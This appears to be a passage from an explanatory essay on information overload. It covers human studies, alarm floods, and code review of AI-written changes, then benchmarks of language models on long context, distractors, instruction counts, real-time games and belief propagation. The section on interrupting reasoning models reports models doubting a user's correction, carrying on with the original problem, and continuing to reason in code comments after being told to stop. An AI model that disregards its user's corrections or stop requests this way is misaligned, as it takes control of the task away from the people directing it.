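| 61 | every third pulse | about 20 |
| 91 | every fourth pulse | about 23 |

The figures show a single drop in output, from 28 to about 21, followed by a plateau, rather than the gradual fall from the maximum that Taylor describes. Output doesn't fall any further as input more than doubles, from 42 to 91 pulses a second. It may fall at still higher rates, but the cell saturates over this range. The figures also don't measure information directly. Miller had to assume that the number of bits was proportional to the number of pulses, because no one knew the cell's code.

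An experiment on people comes closer to what he predicted. In 1957 Alluisi, Muller and Fitts showed people numerals at increasing speeds. People made more errors, and the rate at which they transmitted information levelled off and then declined. The effect was much weaker when the experimenters raised the number of possible numerals instead of the speed. The decline therefore seems to depend more on how many items arrive each second than on how many bits each one carries.

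Bergström (1995), in *Information input overload, does it exist?*, tested for overload by giving students simple arithmetic problems and allowing less time for each new set. At a critical speed the students became confused, whether they worked alone or in groups. Their output then rose slowly instead of falling, which Bergström took as a sign that it was levelling off. This suggests that a person can feel overwhelmed without getting less done, but with only seven individual samples and five group samples, the study cannot rule out a collapse in output in other people or at higher speeds.

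The wider evidence is just as mixed. *Coping with Information Load*, a 1986 review by Rudd and Rudd, reports that output fell at high input in most, but not all, of the experiments by Miller and his colleagues. Small groups given more information per minute made worse decisions in some studies and better ones in others. In a third set, their output rose and then levelled off. Only one study of clinical psychologists making diagnoses found any overload. In the others, accuracy improved or stayed level as the psychologists received more information.

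Much of this disagreement may come from how the experimenters set the pace. The clinical psychologists could take as long as they liked, but Miller's subjects could not. Rudd and Rudd complain that many early experiments forced people to take in a fixed amount in a fixed time, without letting them choose what to look at. They say this is unlike ordinary life, where people search, skim and stop. That is a fair criticism of the experiments as a guide to library users, but air traffic controllers, nurses and stockbrokers can't always choose their pace. Taylor cites the American Stock Exchange in 1959, where information handling broke down after orders suddenly quadrupled.

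When people are forced to keep up, they often filter. In a 1954 experiment, Donald Broadbent read a different list of digits into each of a person's ears. People could deal with both lists at slow speeds, but they increasingly attended to one ear as the speed rose. People can filter well if they know in advance what matters. They can generally answer the correct one of two voices if they are told beforehand which it is, but they do much worse if they are told after both have spoken. They may also drop the wrong thing. When people had to watch a display and listen at the same time, and one source was harder than the other, they neglected the easy material, although it would have taken less effort to process.

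### Shoppers and the limits they set themselves

The best-known dispute about overload concerns shopping. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, varied how many brands people had to choose from and how many facts they received about each. They worked out which brand best matched each person's stated preferences and checked whether the person chose it. They reported that beyond a certain amount of information, people made worse choices but felt more satisfied with them.

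Critics soon questioned the analysis. One problem is that adding brands makes the best one harder to pick by chance. Suppose shoppers pick the best of 4 brands 50% of the time and the best of 12 brands 30% of the time. Their accuracy falls, but guessing would succeed 25% of the time with 4 brands and about 8% with 12, so they go from doing twice as well as chance to 3.6 times as well. According to Rudd and Rudd, reanalyses of the early data and later studies found that more information generally led to better choices. Like the diagnosticians, these shoppers had no time limit.

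Jacoby later took a more moderate position. In *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984), he argued that consumers can be overloaded but generally won't be, because they look at only a small part of the available information and stop well before they reach their limit. This behaviour is an example of Simon's satisficing. Rudd and Rudd give examples from libraries, such as reading only recent work, stopping after the first few items, or asking a colleague instead of searching the catalogue.

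If Jacoby is right, an experimenter who makes people read everything can produce an overload that rarely happens in shops. But people's limits can still lead them to choose worse when they stop early. A shopper who reads two labels out of twelve is not confused and may be quite content, but may have missed the best brand. Studies that test for confusion or falling output will not detect this. To measure it, we would have to compare the shopper's choice with the one they would have made with more time or better help.

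### Simplification and lasting disagreement

People can also cope with too much information by ignoring some connections between facts. Pothos, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information overload for (bounded) rational agents*, argue that this can leave honest people in permanent disagreement. They imagine Alice and Bob trying to decide whether Brexit is a good idea. Both want to reason correctly and are willing to share what they know.

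Suppose Alice's answer to one yes-or-no question depends on nine others, such as whether Brexit will help the economy. The ten questions have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. To reason about every connection between the questions, she needs a probability for each combination. In general, *n* questions with *k* possible answers each have *k*<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Pothos and colleagues estimate that storing *D* probabilities takes *D* log<sub>2</sub> *D* bits, which is about 10,000 bits for ten yes-or-no questions and 21 million for twenty. At 10 bits a second, a person would need roughly 17 minutes to take in the probabilities for ten questions and 24 days for twenty. Working from a sample of the combinations, a common shortcut in statistics, only delays the point at which there are too many to handle.

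Alice can avoid most of this work with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts depend directly on which others. If each of the nine questions depends only on the main one, she needs one probability for the main question and two for each of the others, one for each answer to the main question. She then needs 19 numbers instead of 1,023 (the 1,024th follows because they must all add up to 1).

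However, Bob may leave out different arrows. Suppose both start at even odds that Brexit is bad for the economy, and then exports are weak for five months in a row. Alice's network has an arrow from Brexit to exports, and she considers a weak month twice as likely if Brexit is harmful. If she treats the months as independent, her odds double five times to 32:1, a probability of 97%. Bob's network attributes exports entirely to the world economy, so he learns nothing about Brexit from the same figures and stays at 50%. Both have updated correctly given their assumptions, and another weak month would widen the gap between them.

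Pothos and colleagues point out that the standard theorems guaranteeing agreement no longer hold when people use networks with different structures. One of these theorems, by Robert Aumann, shows that two people who start with the same probabilities must agree once each one's current probability is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. Others show that people who start with different probabilities will converge as evidence accumulates, provided that neither has ruled out the truth completely. Alice and Bob could still resolve their disagreement by comparing their networks, but people often find it hard to explain which things they think depend on which others.

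This mathematical model describes how disagreement could arise, but it doesn't measure how much real disagreement arises this way. Pothos and colleagues set aside emotion, conflicting values and the wish to win an argument, all of which can keep people disagreeing without any overload. An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same evidence and the same diagram and checking whether they agree.

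### Alarm floods

Operators of a failing refinery have to deal with its alarms as they arrive. On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British regulator (Health and Safety Executive, 1997), states that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. No one can read an alarm, work out its cause and act on it in that time. The refinery had also ranked its alarms poorly by importance, so the operators had little help in filtering them.

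The operators also had to diagnose the fault before the explosion. Besides the alarms, the investigators blamed faulty equipment, an earlier change to the plant, and control-room displays that did not give operators an overall view. We can't tell from one accident whether the same operators would have found the fault in time with only ten alarms.

Hospitals have a slower version of the problem. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. They also checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

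That last figure makes it hard to say whether a nurse who ignores an alarm is overloaded. The nurse may have no time to respond, or may have learned that most alarms mean nothing. Extra staff would help in the first case but might change little in the second, where the remedy is a more accurate monitor.

### Code review under AI-written volume

Programmers now face something similar as AI tools write more of their companies' software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed change to the company's code that colleagues normally check before merging. The paper uses records of 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 to compare how fast the company wrote code with how fast its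 people could review it.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers had reached their limit for careful review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), close to the growth in reviewers, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

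Several of Miller's adjustments are visible here. Work queued at first. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company then added AI reviewers as another channel and let more changes through without human review. Approval without comment may be a form of approximation, though a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

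Yet the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. One possible explanation is that much of the old human review was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers caught most of what people used to catch. If so, the company shed review work that people did not need to do.

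The same figures would appear if quality had slipped unnoticed. A reviewer who approves everything unread produces a very high merge rate, so this measure cannot show whether reviewers are still checking. Reversals count only the faults that someone has found and decided to undo. The share of pull requests that are reversed can also fall while the number of reversals grows. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals. They also looked for an increase in bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no clear one. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Judged by useful output, the study shows that reviewers were overloaded but leaves open whether the company lost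 anything by it.

The company had unusually generous budgets for AI tools, so its figures may not be typical. But thin review also appears in open-source software, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Using AI reviewers may not remove the strain either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI reviewers with how much they struggled with the volume of reviews, and the results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. The comparison can't establish cause and effect, because developers already struggling with volume may be the most likely to turn to AI.

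## Overload in language models

AI reviewers move some of the reading from people to language models, which have limits of their own. Companies advertise the size of a model's context window, which can reach a million tokens, but a model may give worse answers long before the window is full. People use the word overload for four different causes:

- the length of the input, whatever it contains;
- irrelevant or misleading text;
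- similar items that compete with the one the model needs;
- too many instructions or tools at once.

A long email thread about a meeting can involve all four causes. It takes up a lot of space, most of it is unrelated to the meeting, it mentions several dates that no longer apply, and everyone in it has asked for something. To tell the causes apart, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

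### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They divided each short problem into a question and the evidence needed to answer it, then added filler, up to about 30,000 tokens. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises.

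To make the evidence as easy to find as possible, Du and colleagues kept it in one piece at the very start, followed by the filler and then the question. Nelson Liu and colleagues had reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models use information less reliably in the middle of a long text than at the start or the end. In a separate test, Du and colleagues asked for a word-for-word copy of the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering the same problems still fell by 24.2%.

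The filler in this test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues removed the distraction in stages:

- They replaced the essays with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy fell by 7 points in mathematics and 48 points in addition.
- They moved the evidence to just before the question and put all the spaces in front of it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B, another small model.
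- They put the evidence back at the start and masked the filler, so that attention gave it no weight at all.

Masking left the model with the same usable text as in the short version, but with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell on every task:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
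|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

In one failure with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, then concluded that it could not compute x2 + 46 because the value of x2 was missing.

Filler got no attention in the masked test, so that result cannot be explained by filler drawing attention away from the evidence. Du and colleagues point to training. A model tracks each token's position, and it may handle gaps of thousands of tokens badly if its training rarely placed related pieces of text that far apart. This doesn't obviously explain the test in which the evidence came just before the question, because the gap between them stayed small. However, the spaces in that test were visible and could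 have taken up some attention. Since each test leaves one possible cause in place, the case for length alone depends on taking them together.

The abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85%, but some larger models lost little or nothing. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition right. In mathematics, GPT-4o did 7 points worse and Gemini did 6.2 points better. All five models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier.

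### Irrelevant text

The content of the filler matters too. Llama lost 59 points on addition problems with about 7,000 tokens of essays as filler, more than it lost with 30,000 spaces.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows why shortening a prompt can be a misleading test of whether irrelevant text harms a model's answers. Shortening removes irrelevant text, which may help, but it can also remove facts the model needs. Experimenters often cut from the middle of the prompt, and some cite the lost-in-the-middle result as a reason to do so, but a model may still need information that it has trouble using.

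Arjmandi's main test used BABILong, a set of puzzles that hides simple sentences about people, objects and rooms in the text of old books. A typical question asks where someone or something is. He gave four models 240 of these puzzles, some with no book text and others with up to 32,000 tokens, and shortened each prompt in two ways. One cut out the middle, whatever it contained. The other kept every sentence about the people and objects and cut only the book text. These are the scores, out of 1, for the full prompts and for prompts cut to a quarter of their length:

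| Model | Full prompt | Middle cut out | Only book text cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.308 | 0.950 |

Cutting out the middle of the prompts made every model much worse, but fewer than 1% of the cut prompts still contained all the facts, so the result mainly shows the effect of missing facts. When Arjmandi kept the facts, Haiku and Sonnet improved by clear margins, while the changes for Opus and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the smaller models' gain may come from how they worded their answers, because the scoring accepted only an exact match on the first line.

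Arjmandi explains the lack of improvement in the two larger models by saying that they were already at their ceiling. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, which had almost nothing left to gain, but less so for Opus, which was getting more than a quarter of the puzzles wrong. His breakdown by task suggests another explanation:

| Claude Opus 4.7 | No book text | 32,000 tokens | Cut to a quarter, facts kept |
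|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need one fact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The book text didn't hurt Opus's performance on questions that needed one fact, but it hurt performance badly on questions that needed two. Cutting 32,000 tokens to about 8,000 didn't help with the two-fact questions, perhaps because 8,000 was still too many. Each score in this breakdown comes from only 20 puzzles, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 is too large to dismiss.

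It can also be hard to tell which text is irrelevant. In another of Arjmandi's tests, a model has to reproduce one reply from a long conversation. When he kept that reply and the requests that identified it but cut other parts of the conversation, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112, apparently because some of the cut text had been useful. In a task such as finding the most common label in a list, no items can be cut because every one affects the count.

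### Old values that compete with new ones

Out-of-date information can give a model plausible wrong answers, which the old books in BABILong rarely do. Suppose a hospital record lists a hundred blood pressure readings for one patient, and a doctor asks a model for the latest. The earlier readings are in the same format and were all correct once. When old information gets in the way of new information like this, psychologists call it proactive interference.

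In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of items whose values kept changing, then asked for the latest value of each. The correct answer came immediately before the question, according to *Learning to Forget* (2026), so the models did not have to look far back. Accuracy still fell towards zero as old values accumulated. The decline was log-linear, so each doubling of the number of old values lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

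The proposed explanation is that old values, though individually weaker, outweigh the new one by their number. Suppose the latest reading gets ten times as much attention as each earlier one. With 10 earlier readings, it gets 10 parts out of 20, or half of the total. With 90, it gets 10 parts out of 100, or a tenth. Blank spaces compete much less because they do not resemble an answer. (A model's own earlier mistakes can also compete with correct information, as a later section explains.)

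The errors fit this account when there were few old values. Wang and Sun found that wrong answers were then usually values that had only just gone out of date. With more old values, the wrong answers came from much further back in the list. Under the heaviest interference, models often gave either a value that had never appeared or one of the first few in the list.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares this with the opposite problem, in which new items interfere with old ones. In all 39 models tested, old items interfered with new ones more than the reverse, whereas people who learn pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern. Invented answers made up less than 1% of the results. This differs from Wang and Sun's account and may reflect a lighter load. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so a doctor would have had no warning that a reading was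 old.

### Too many instructions

A company may give a model dozens of rules about tone, length, format and subjects to avoid. Each rule may be easy to follow on its own, but the model has to apply all of them as it writes. Only a few may matter at any point, and picking these out is likely to be difficult.

Breaking one rule out of many does not prove that a model is overloaded, because small risks add up. Harada and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how often GPT-4o followed various instructions when it received them one at a time:

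| Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Include certain keywords | 98% |
| Avoid certain keywords | 95% |
| Keep to a number of paragraphs | 87% |
| Keep to a number of characters | 81% |
| Keep to a number of sentences | 73% |

If these rates stayed the same when GPT-4o received all five instructions together, and the failures were independent, it would satisfy all five only 48% of the time. We can attribute the failures to the number of instructions only if the rate for each instruction falls when they are given together.

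*Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures this with a deliberately simple task. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to apply rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The rules were independent, and a program could check every replacement. Across 2,958 requests, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

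Stronger models can follow many rules before their performance drops. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include in a piece of writing. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply.

A model's success rate can fall while the number of rules it follows rises. Suppose a model follows 95% of 40 rules and 60% of 100. The number it follows rises from 38 to 60, and the number it breaks rises from 2 to 40. The second result is more useful if the rules are spelling corrections, but both are useless if the rules are legal requirements and breaking any one of them makes a contract void.

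Tools could cause a similar overload, because a model has to read a description of each tool and choose the right one. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) tested models on a simulated smartphone with 101 tools for tasks such as sending messages and booking taxis. It did not vary the number of tools, so the results can't show how much harm the number did. In one version, helper agents took over some of the apps. Llama 4 Maverick made fewer mistakes with its tools when it had more helpers, but Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, got no better results for the number of tokens it used. This would fit with the tools overloading only the weaker model, but using helpers also changes how an agent plans and communicates.

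### Why a context window is not a capacity

The experiments give no fixed number of tokens at which a model becomes overloaded, even though its context window is fixed. With the same 32,000 tokens of book text, Opus 4.7 answered one kind of question perfectly and got another kind wrong more than half the time. GPT-4o mini could handle half as many rules when it had to apply them more often. GPT-5.5 had very little trouble with the same BABILong prompts that Haiku struggled with. Overload therefore depends on both the model and the task, so saying that a model can handle a certain number of tokens means little without specifying the task.

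Improved models have reduced some of these problems. GPT-5.5 is much less affected by irrelevant text than the small models that Du and colleagues studied, although the tests were different. It may show the same weakness on a harder task. Arjmandi's prompts were well short of a million tokens, and AI companies have released newer models since his tests, so his scores don't show where current models reach their limits.

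### Reasoning while the world changes

None of the experiments so far limited how long the model could take to answer. A chain of thought often improves an answer, but it takes time to write, and outside a test the situation may change before the model has finished.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running while a model reasons. The player must cross a busy road, steer a growing snake towards food, or cook with a partner. They measured time in tokens so that hardware speed would not affect the results. The game advances one step each time the model writes a set number of tokens. If the model has not chosen a move by then, the game makes a default one, such as carrying straight on.

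One study compared a planning agent, which wrote a long chain of thought, with a reactive agent, which chose a move at every step with little reasoning. With 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent scored 0.92 out of 1. With 4,000, it scored 0.05 because its plans were out of date by the time it finished them. In one game, it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while it was planning. Time pressure did not affect the reactive agent's score, but that score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The reactive agent tended to go for the nearest food and trap itself.

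The games were slow by human standards. The models took about 0.047 seconds to write each token, so 4,000 tokens took just over three minutes. Most people could steer a snake that moved once every three minutes. The planning agent did no better when steps were timed by the clock. With six minutes per step, it scored 0.12 at crossing the road, 0.04 at Snake and 0 at cooking.

Stopping a long chain of thought at the deadline didn't help, because the model usually had no move ready. Wen and colleagues had more success running a planner alongside a reactive agent that could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. This pair scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games.

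Froger and colleagues found a similar conflict between quality and speed in more practical tasks. In one, the agent had to message several colleagues to ask who would order a taxi, and order one itself if nobody had answered after three minutes. They tested GPT-5 with three amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Tasks with many steps | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
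| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Additional reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's success rate on tasks with many steps but reduced its already low success rate on timed tasks to zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was reasoning, its score on timed tasks at the high reasoning setting rose from 0 to 34.4%. The remaining failures had other causes; for example, some tasks required several actions at almost the same moment, but the software that ran the agents allowed only one at a time.

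As with Russell and Subramanian's three procedures, the fastest method is not always best. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), language models play the fighting game Street Fighter. They win more often as their responses get faster, up to a point. Beyond that point, they win less often because they make too many bad moves.

### Late moves and wrong moves

An agent that loses a real-time game may have moved too late or made the wrong move. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) counted these failures separately in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger, where a frog crosses a busy road, and tested them on a crossing they had not practised. One copy trained in a game that paused until it moved. Another trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning, so that it always moved in time. A third trained in a game that kept running while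 it reasoned and gradually sped up, and it saw new positions before it had finished reasoning.

| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Moved too late | Made a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Game waits | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limit | 400 | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Fixed limit | 50 | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Game moves | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Game moves | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

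The copy trained in a waiting game never made a wrong move, but at 50 tokens per step it lost every game because it moved too late. The copy with the fixed limit made wrong moves instead of late ones. The third copy could decide when a position needed more thought, and it won far more often than the others at the higher speed.

All three copies had the same number of parameters and ran under the same time limits. Many of the losses were therefore avoidable in Russell and Subramanian's sense. The result may not carry over to other settings, because Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games. Their method also depends on slowing the game down at the start of training, which is impossible in the physical world.

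### When new information arrives halfway

A model may also have to revise its reasoning when new information arrives partway through. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models at various points in their reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. In one test, they gave the model an altered problem and supplied a correction after it had started work. For example, one correction changed the lowest possible score in a programming problem from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

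The models often had room to write much more, so lack of time does not explain all of the failures. In many of them, the model questioned whether the correction was right and carried on with the original version. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, stating that the user's correction was genuine. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions, although it gave the model no extra capacity. The models still struggled with harder mathematics and programming questions, perhaps partly because they had to revise long solutions.

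Asking a model for a faster answer can also backfire. On hard problems, some models responded by abandoning their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When Wu and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning early, the models often continued reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they sometimes wrote the rest as comments in the code.

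## Counting the same evidence more than once

The prospector with the photocopied survey went from 75% to 90% confidence by counting one report twice. If his own conclusion keeps coming back to him and he treats it as new evidence, he can repeat the mistake until he is almost certain, even with plenty of time to think. Some computer programs reason by passing messages between claims, and they make the same mistake in a form simple enough for us to calculate its effect.

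### Passing messages without an echo

Belief propagation is a method for working out the probabilities of many related claims. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described it in 1986. The number of combinations to check doubles with each yes-or-no claim, as it did with Alice's questions about Brexit, but the work of belief propagation can grow in proportion to the number of claims. Each claim is a node in a network, and a link joins two claims that bear directly on each other. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, sets out how a node X prepares a message for its neighbour Y:

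1. X combines its own evidence with the messages from all its neighbours except Y.
2. X converts the result into probabilities for Y, using the strength of the link between them.
3. X scales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and sends them to Y.

All the nodes do this at the same time, over and over. A node finds its own belief by combining its evidence with the latest messages from every neighbour, including Y.

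Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want to know whether a field holds oil. Ana and Carla each talk only to Ben. Ana has a survey that favours oil by 3:1, which is 1.10 in log-odds. Carla has one that counts against oil by 2:1, or −0.69. Ben has no survey. He tells Carla about Ana's survey and Ana about Carla's. All three end up with log-odds of 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, which is odds of 3:2, or a 60% probability of oil. Each has counted each survey once, because Ben never tells either woman what she told him.

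Neighbouring nodes can also stand for different claims, such as whether each of two fields contains oil. If the second field matches the first 80% of the time, a 75% chance of oil in the first gives the second a chance of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, so the evidence is weaker for the second field than for the first.

Pearl proved that belief propagation gives the exact answer on a tree, a network with only one path between any two nodes.

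### What a loop changes

Now suppose Ana is the only one with a survey, and she and Carla start talking too. Ana tells Ben about her evidence, Ben tells Carla, and Carla tells Ana that there is evidence of 3:1 for oil. Carla has followed the rule, which only requires her to leave out what Ana told her directly. Ana treats the message as new evidence, adds another 1.10 and passes the higher figure on to Ben. The same evidence also goes the other way round, from Ana to Carla to Ben.

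*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013) quotes Pearl's warning that messages "may circulate indefinitely around the loops". Pearl expected the beliefs to settle in most cases, but not at the correct probabilities.

Weiss explains the error by unrolling the loop into a long chain. After any number of rounds, each node's belief is exactly right for such a chain, which contains many copies of Ana, each with her own survey. Ana's belief would therefore be correct if there were many surveys, but there is only one.

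### The arithmetic of a loop

The size of the error depends on the loop gain, the fraction of a signal's strength that returns after one trip round the loop. In the simplest case, evidence with log-odds *E* travels round in one direction and a fraction *g* comes back each time. The agent adds *gE* after one trip, *g*²*E* after two, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total is

*E* + *gE* + *g*²*E* + … = *E*/(1 − *g*).

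For a survey that favours oil by 3:1:

| Loop gain | Log-odds multiplied by | Final odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3:1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9:1 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 81:1 | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59,049:1 | 99.998% |

A gain of 0.5 has the same effect as one photocopy. When the gain is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. At exactly 1, every trip multiplies the odds by 3, and ten trips raise them to 177,147 to 1. At 1.1, ten trips raise them to about 700 million to 1.

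The loop strengthens misleading surveys as much as accurate ones, and evidence against oil as much as evidence for it. Suppose a second survey of equal strength comes out negative after the first has gone round many times. With a gain of 0.9, the loop eventually multiplies both by ten and the agent correctly returns to even odds, although it takes about seven trips to lose half of its false confidence. With a gain of 1, the agent never returns to even odds. If the positive survey has gone round ten times before the negative one arrives, the agent will always have counted it ten more times, and the odds will stay at 59,049:1 in favour of oil. With a higher gain, the odds keep rising.

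Belief propagation differs from this simple case because evidence travels around the loop in both directions and each link limits how much can pass. Suppose three fields form a triangle, and each link favours a match between its two fields by 4:1. Only one field has been surveyed, and the result favours oil by 3:1. The links favour neither oil nor its absence, so the correct confidence that this field has oil is still 75%. Belief propagation settles at about 5:1, or 83%. If the links favour a match by 19:1, it settles at about 56:1, or 98%.

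Confidence stays finite in this example because a message across a 4:1 link cannot be stronger than 4:1, however confident the sender is. Murphy and colleagues report more generally that belief propagation on a network with a single loop settles unless every link is certain. People who repeat a rumour word for word act almost like certain links, because nothing weakens the claim as it passes between them.

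### Loops that still give the right answer

Despite Pearl's warning, engineers found that belief propagation works very well for turbo codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data, even though the networks contain loops. Murphy and colleagues tested whether it also works well on other problems, using two kinds of artificial network and ALARM, a network that medical experts built for monitoring patients in intensive care. Belief propagation settled after an average of 9 to 15 rounds, and its probabilities were close to the exact ones.

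Loopy belief propagation failed on a much larger medical network that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and other findings. In all four patient cases that Murphy and colleagues tried, nearly every disease's probability kept jumping between two quite different values. This was partly because the diseases were rare, with a typical rate of about one in a thousand. When the researchers replaced these rates with random ones between 0 and 1, all four cases settled close to the correct answer. Averaging the two values gave poor results. Blending each message with the previous one reduced the jumping, but several of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong. A doctor could not use the original output, so in this case the loops made the program unusable rather than overconfident.

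Weiss explains the successes by noting that a loop may repeat all the evidence equally. Counting everything three times inflates confidence but does not change which answer the evidence favors. He proved that on a single loop of yes-or-no claims, belief propagation always picks the more probable answer for each claim, even though its confidence is wrong. That is good enough for reading a transmitted message, where the receiver only needs to know whether each bit is a 0 or a 1.

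A similar result holds for Gaussian models, in which quantities follow bell curves and depend on one another linearly. Weiss and Freeman (1999), in *Correctness of Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology*, showed that if the messages settle, the means are correct for a network of any shape. But the variances, which measure uncertainty as the average squared error, are generally wrong.

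For example, three rooms might all open onto one another. Each has a thermometer whose errors have a variance of 5, and the difference in temperature between any two rooms has a variance of 2.5. The thermometers read 27, 20 and 20 degrees. An exact calculation gives temperatures of 23, 22 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 2.14. Belief propagation gives the same temperatures, but each with a variance of only 1.67.

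### Two trackers and a van that turns

A wrong variance may do no harm if we only want the current temperature, but it matters once another reading arrives, because the variance determines how far the new reading should move the estimate.

Suppose a car tracks a van and estimates its position with a variance of 4 square metres. It sends the estimate to a truck that has no information of its own, so both now hold the same estimate. They then exchange estimates and combine them by the usual rule for independent estimates, which adds the reciprocals of the variances:

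1/*P* = 1/*P*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*P*<sub>2</sub>.

This gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so each claims a variance of 2. If they exchange again, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and each claims a variance of 1. Averaging a number with itself leaves it the same, so the estimated position has not changed and its true variance is still 4.

The usual way to update the estimate gives a new measurement a weight of *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the claimed variance and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose *R* is 4 and a new measurement puts the van 10 metres from the current estimate:

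| Exchanges | Claimed variance | True variance | Weight of new measurement | Estimate moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 5 m |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 3.3 m |
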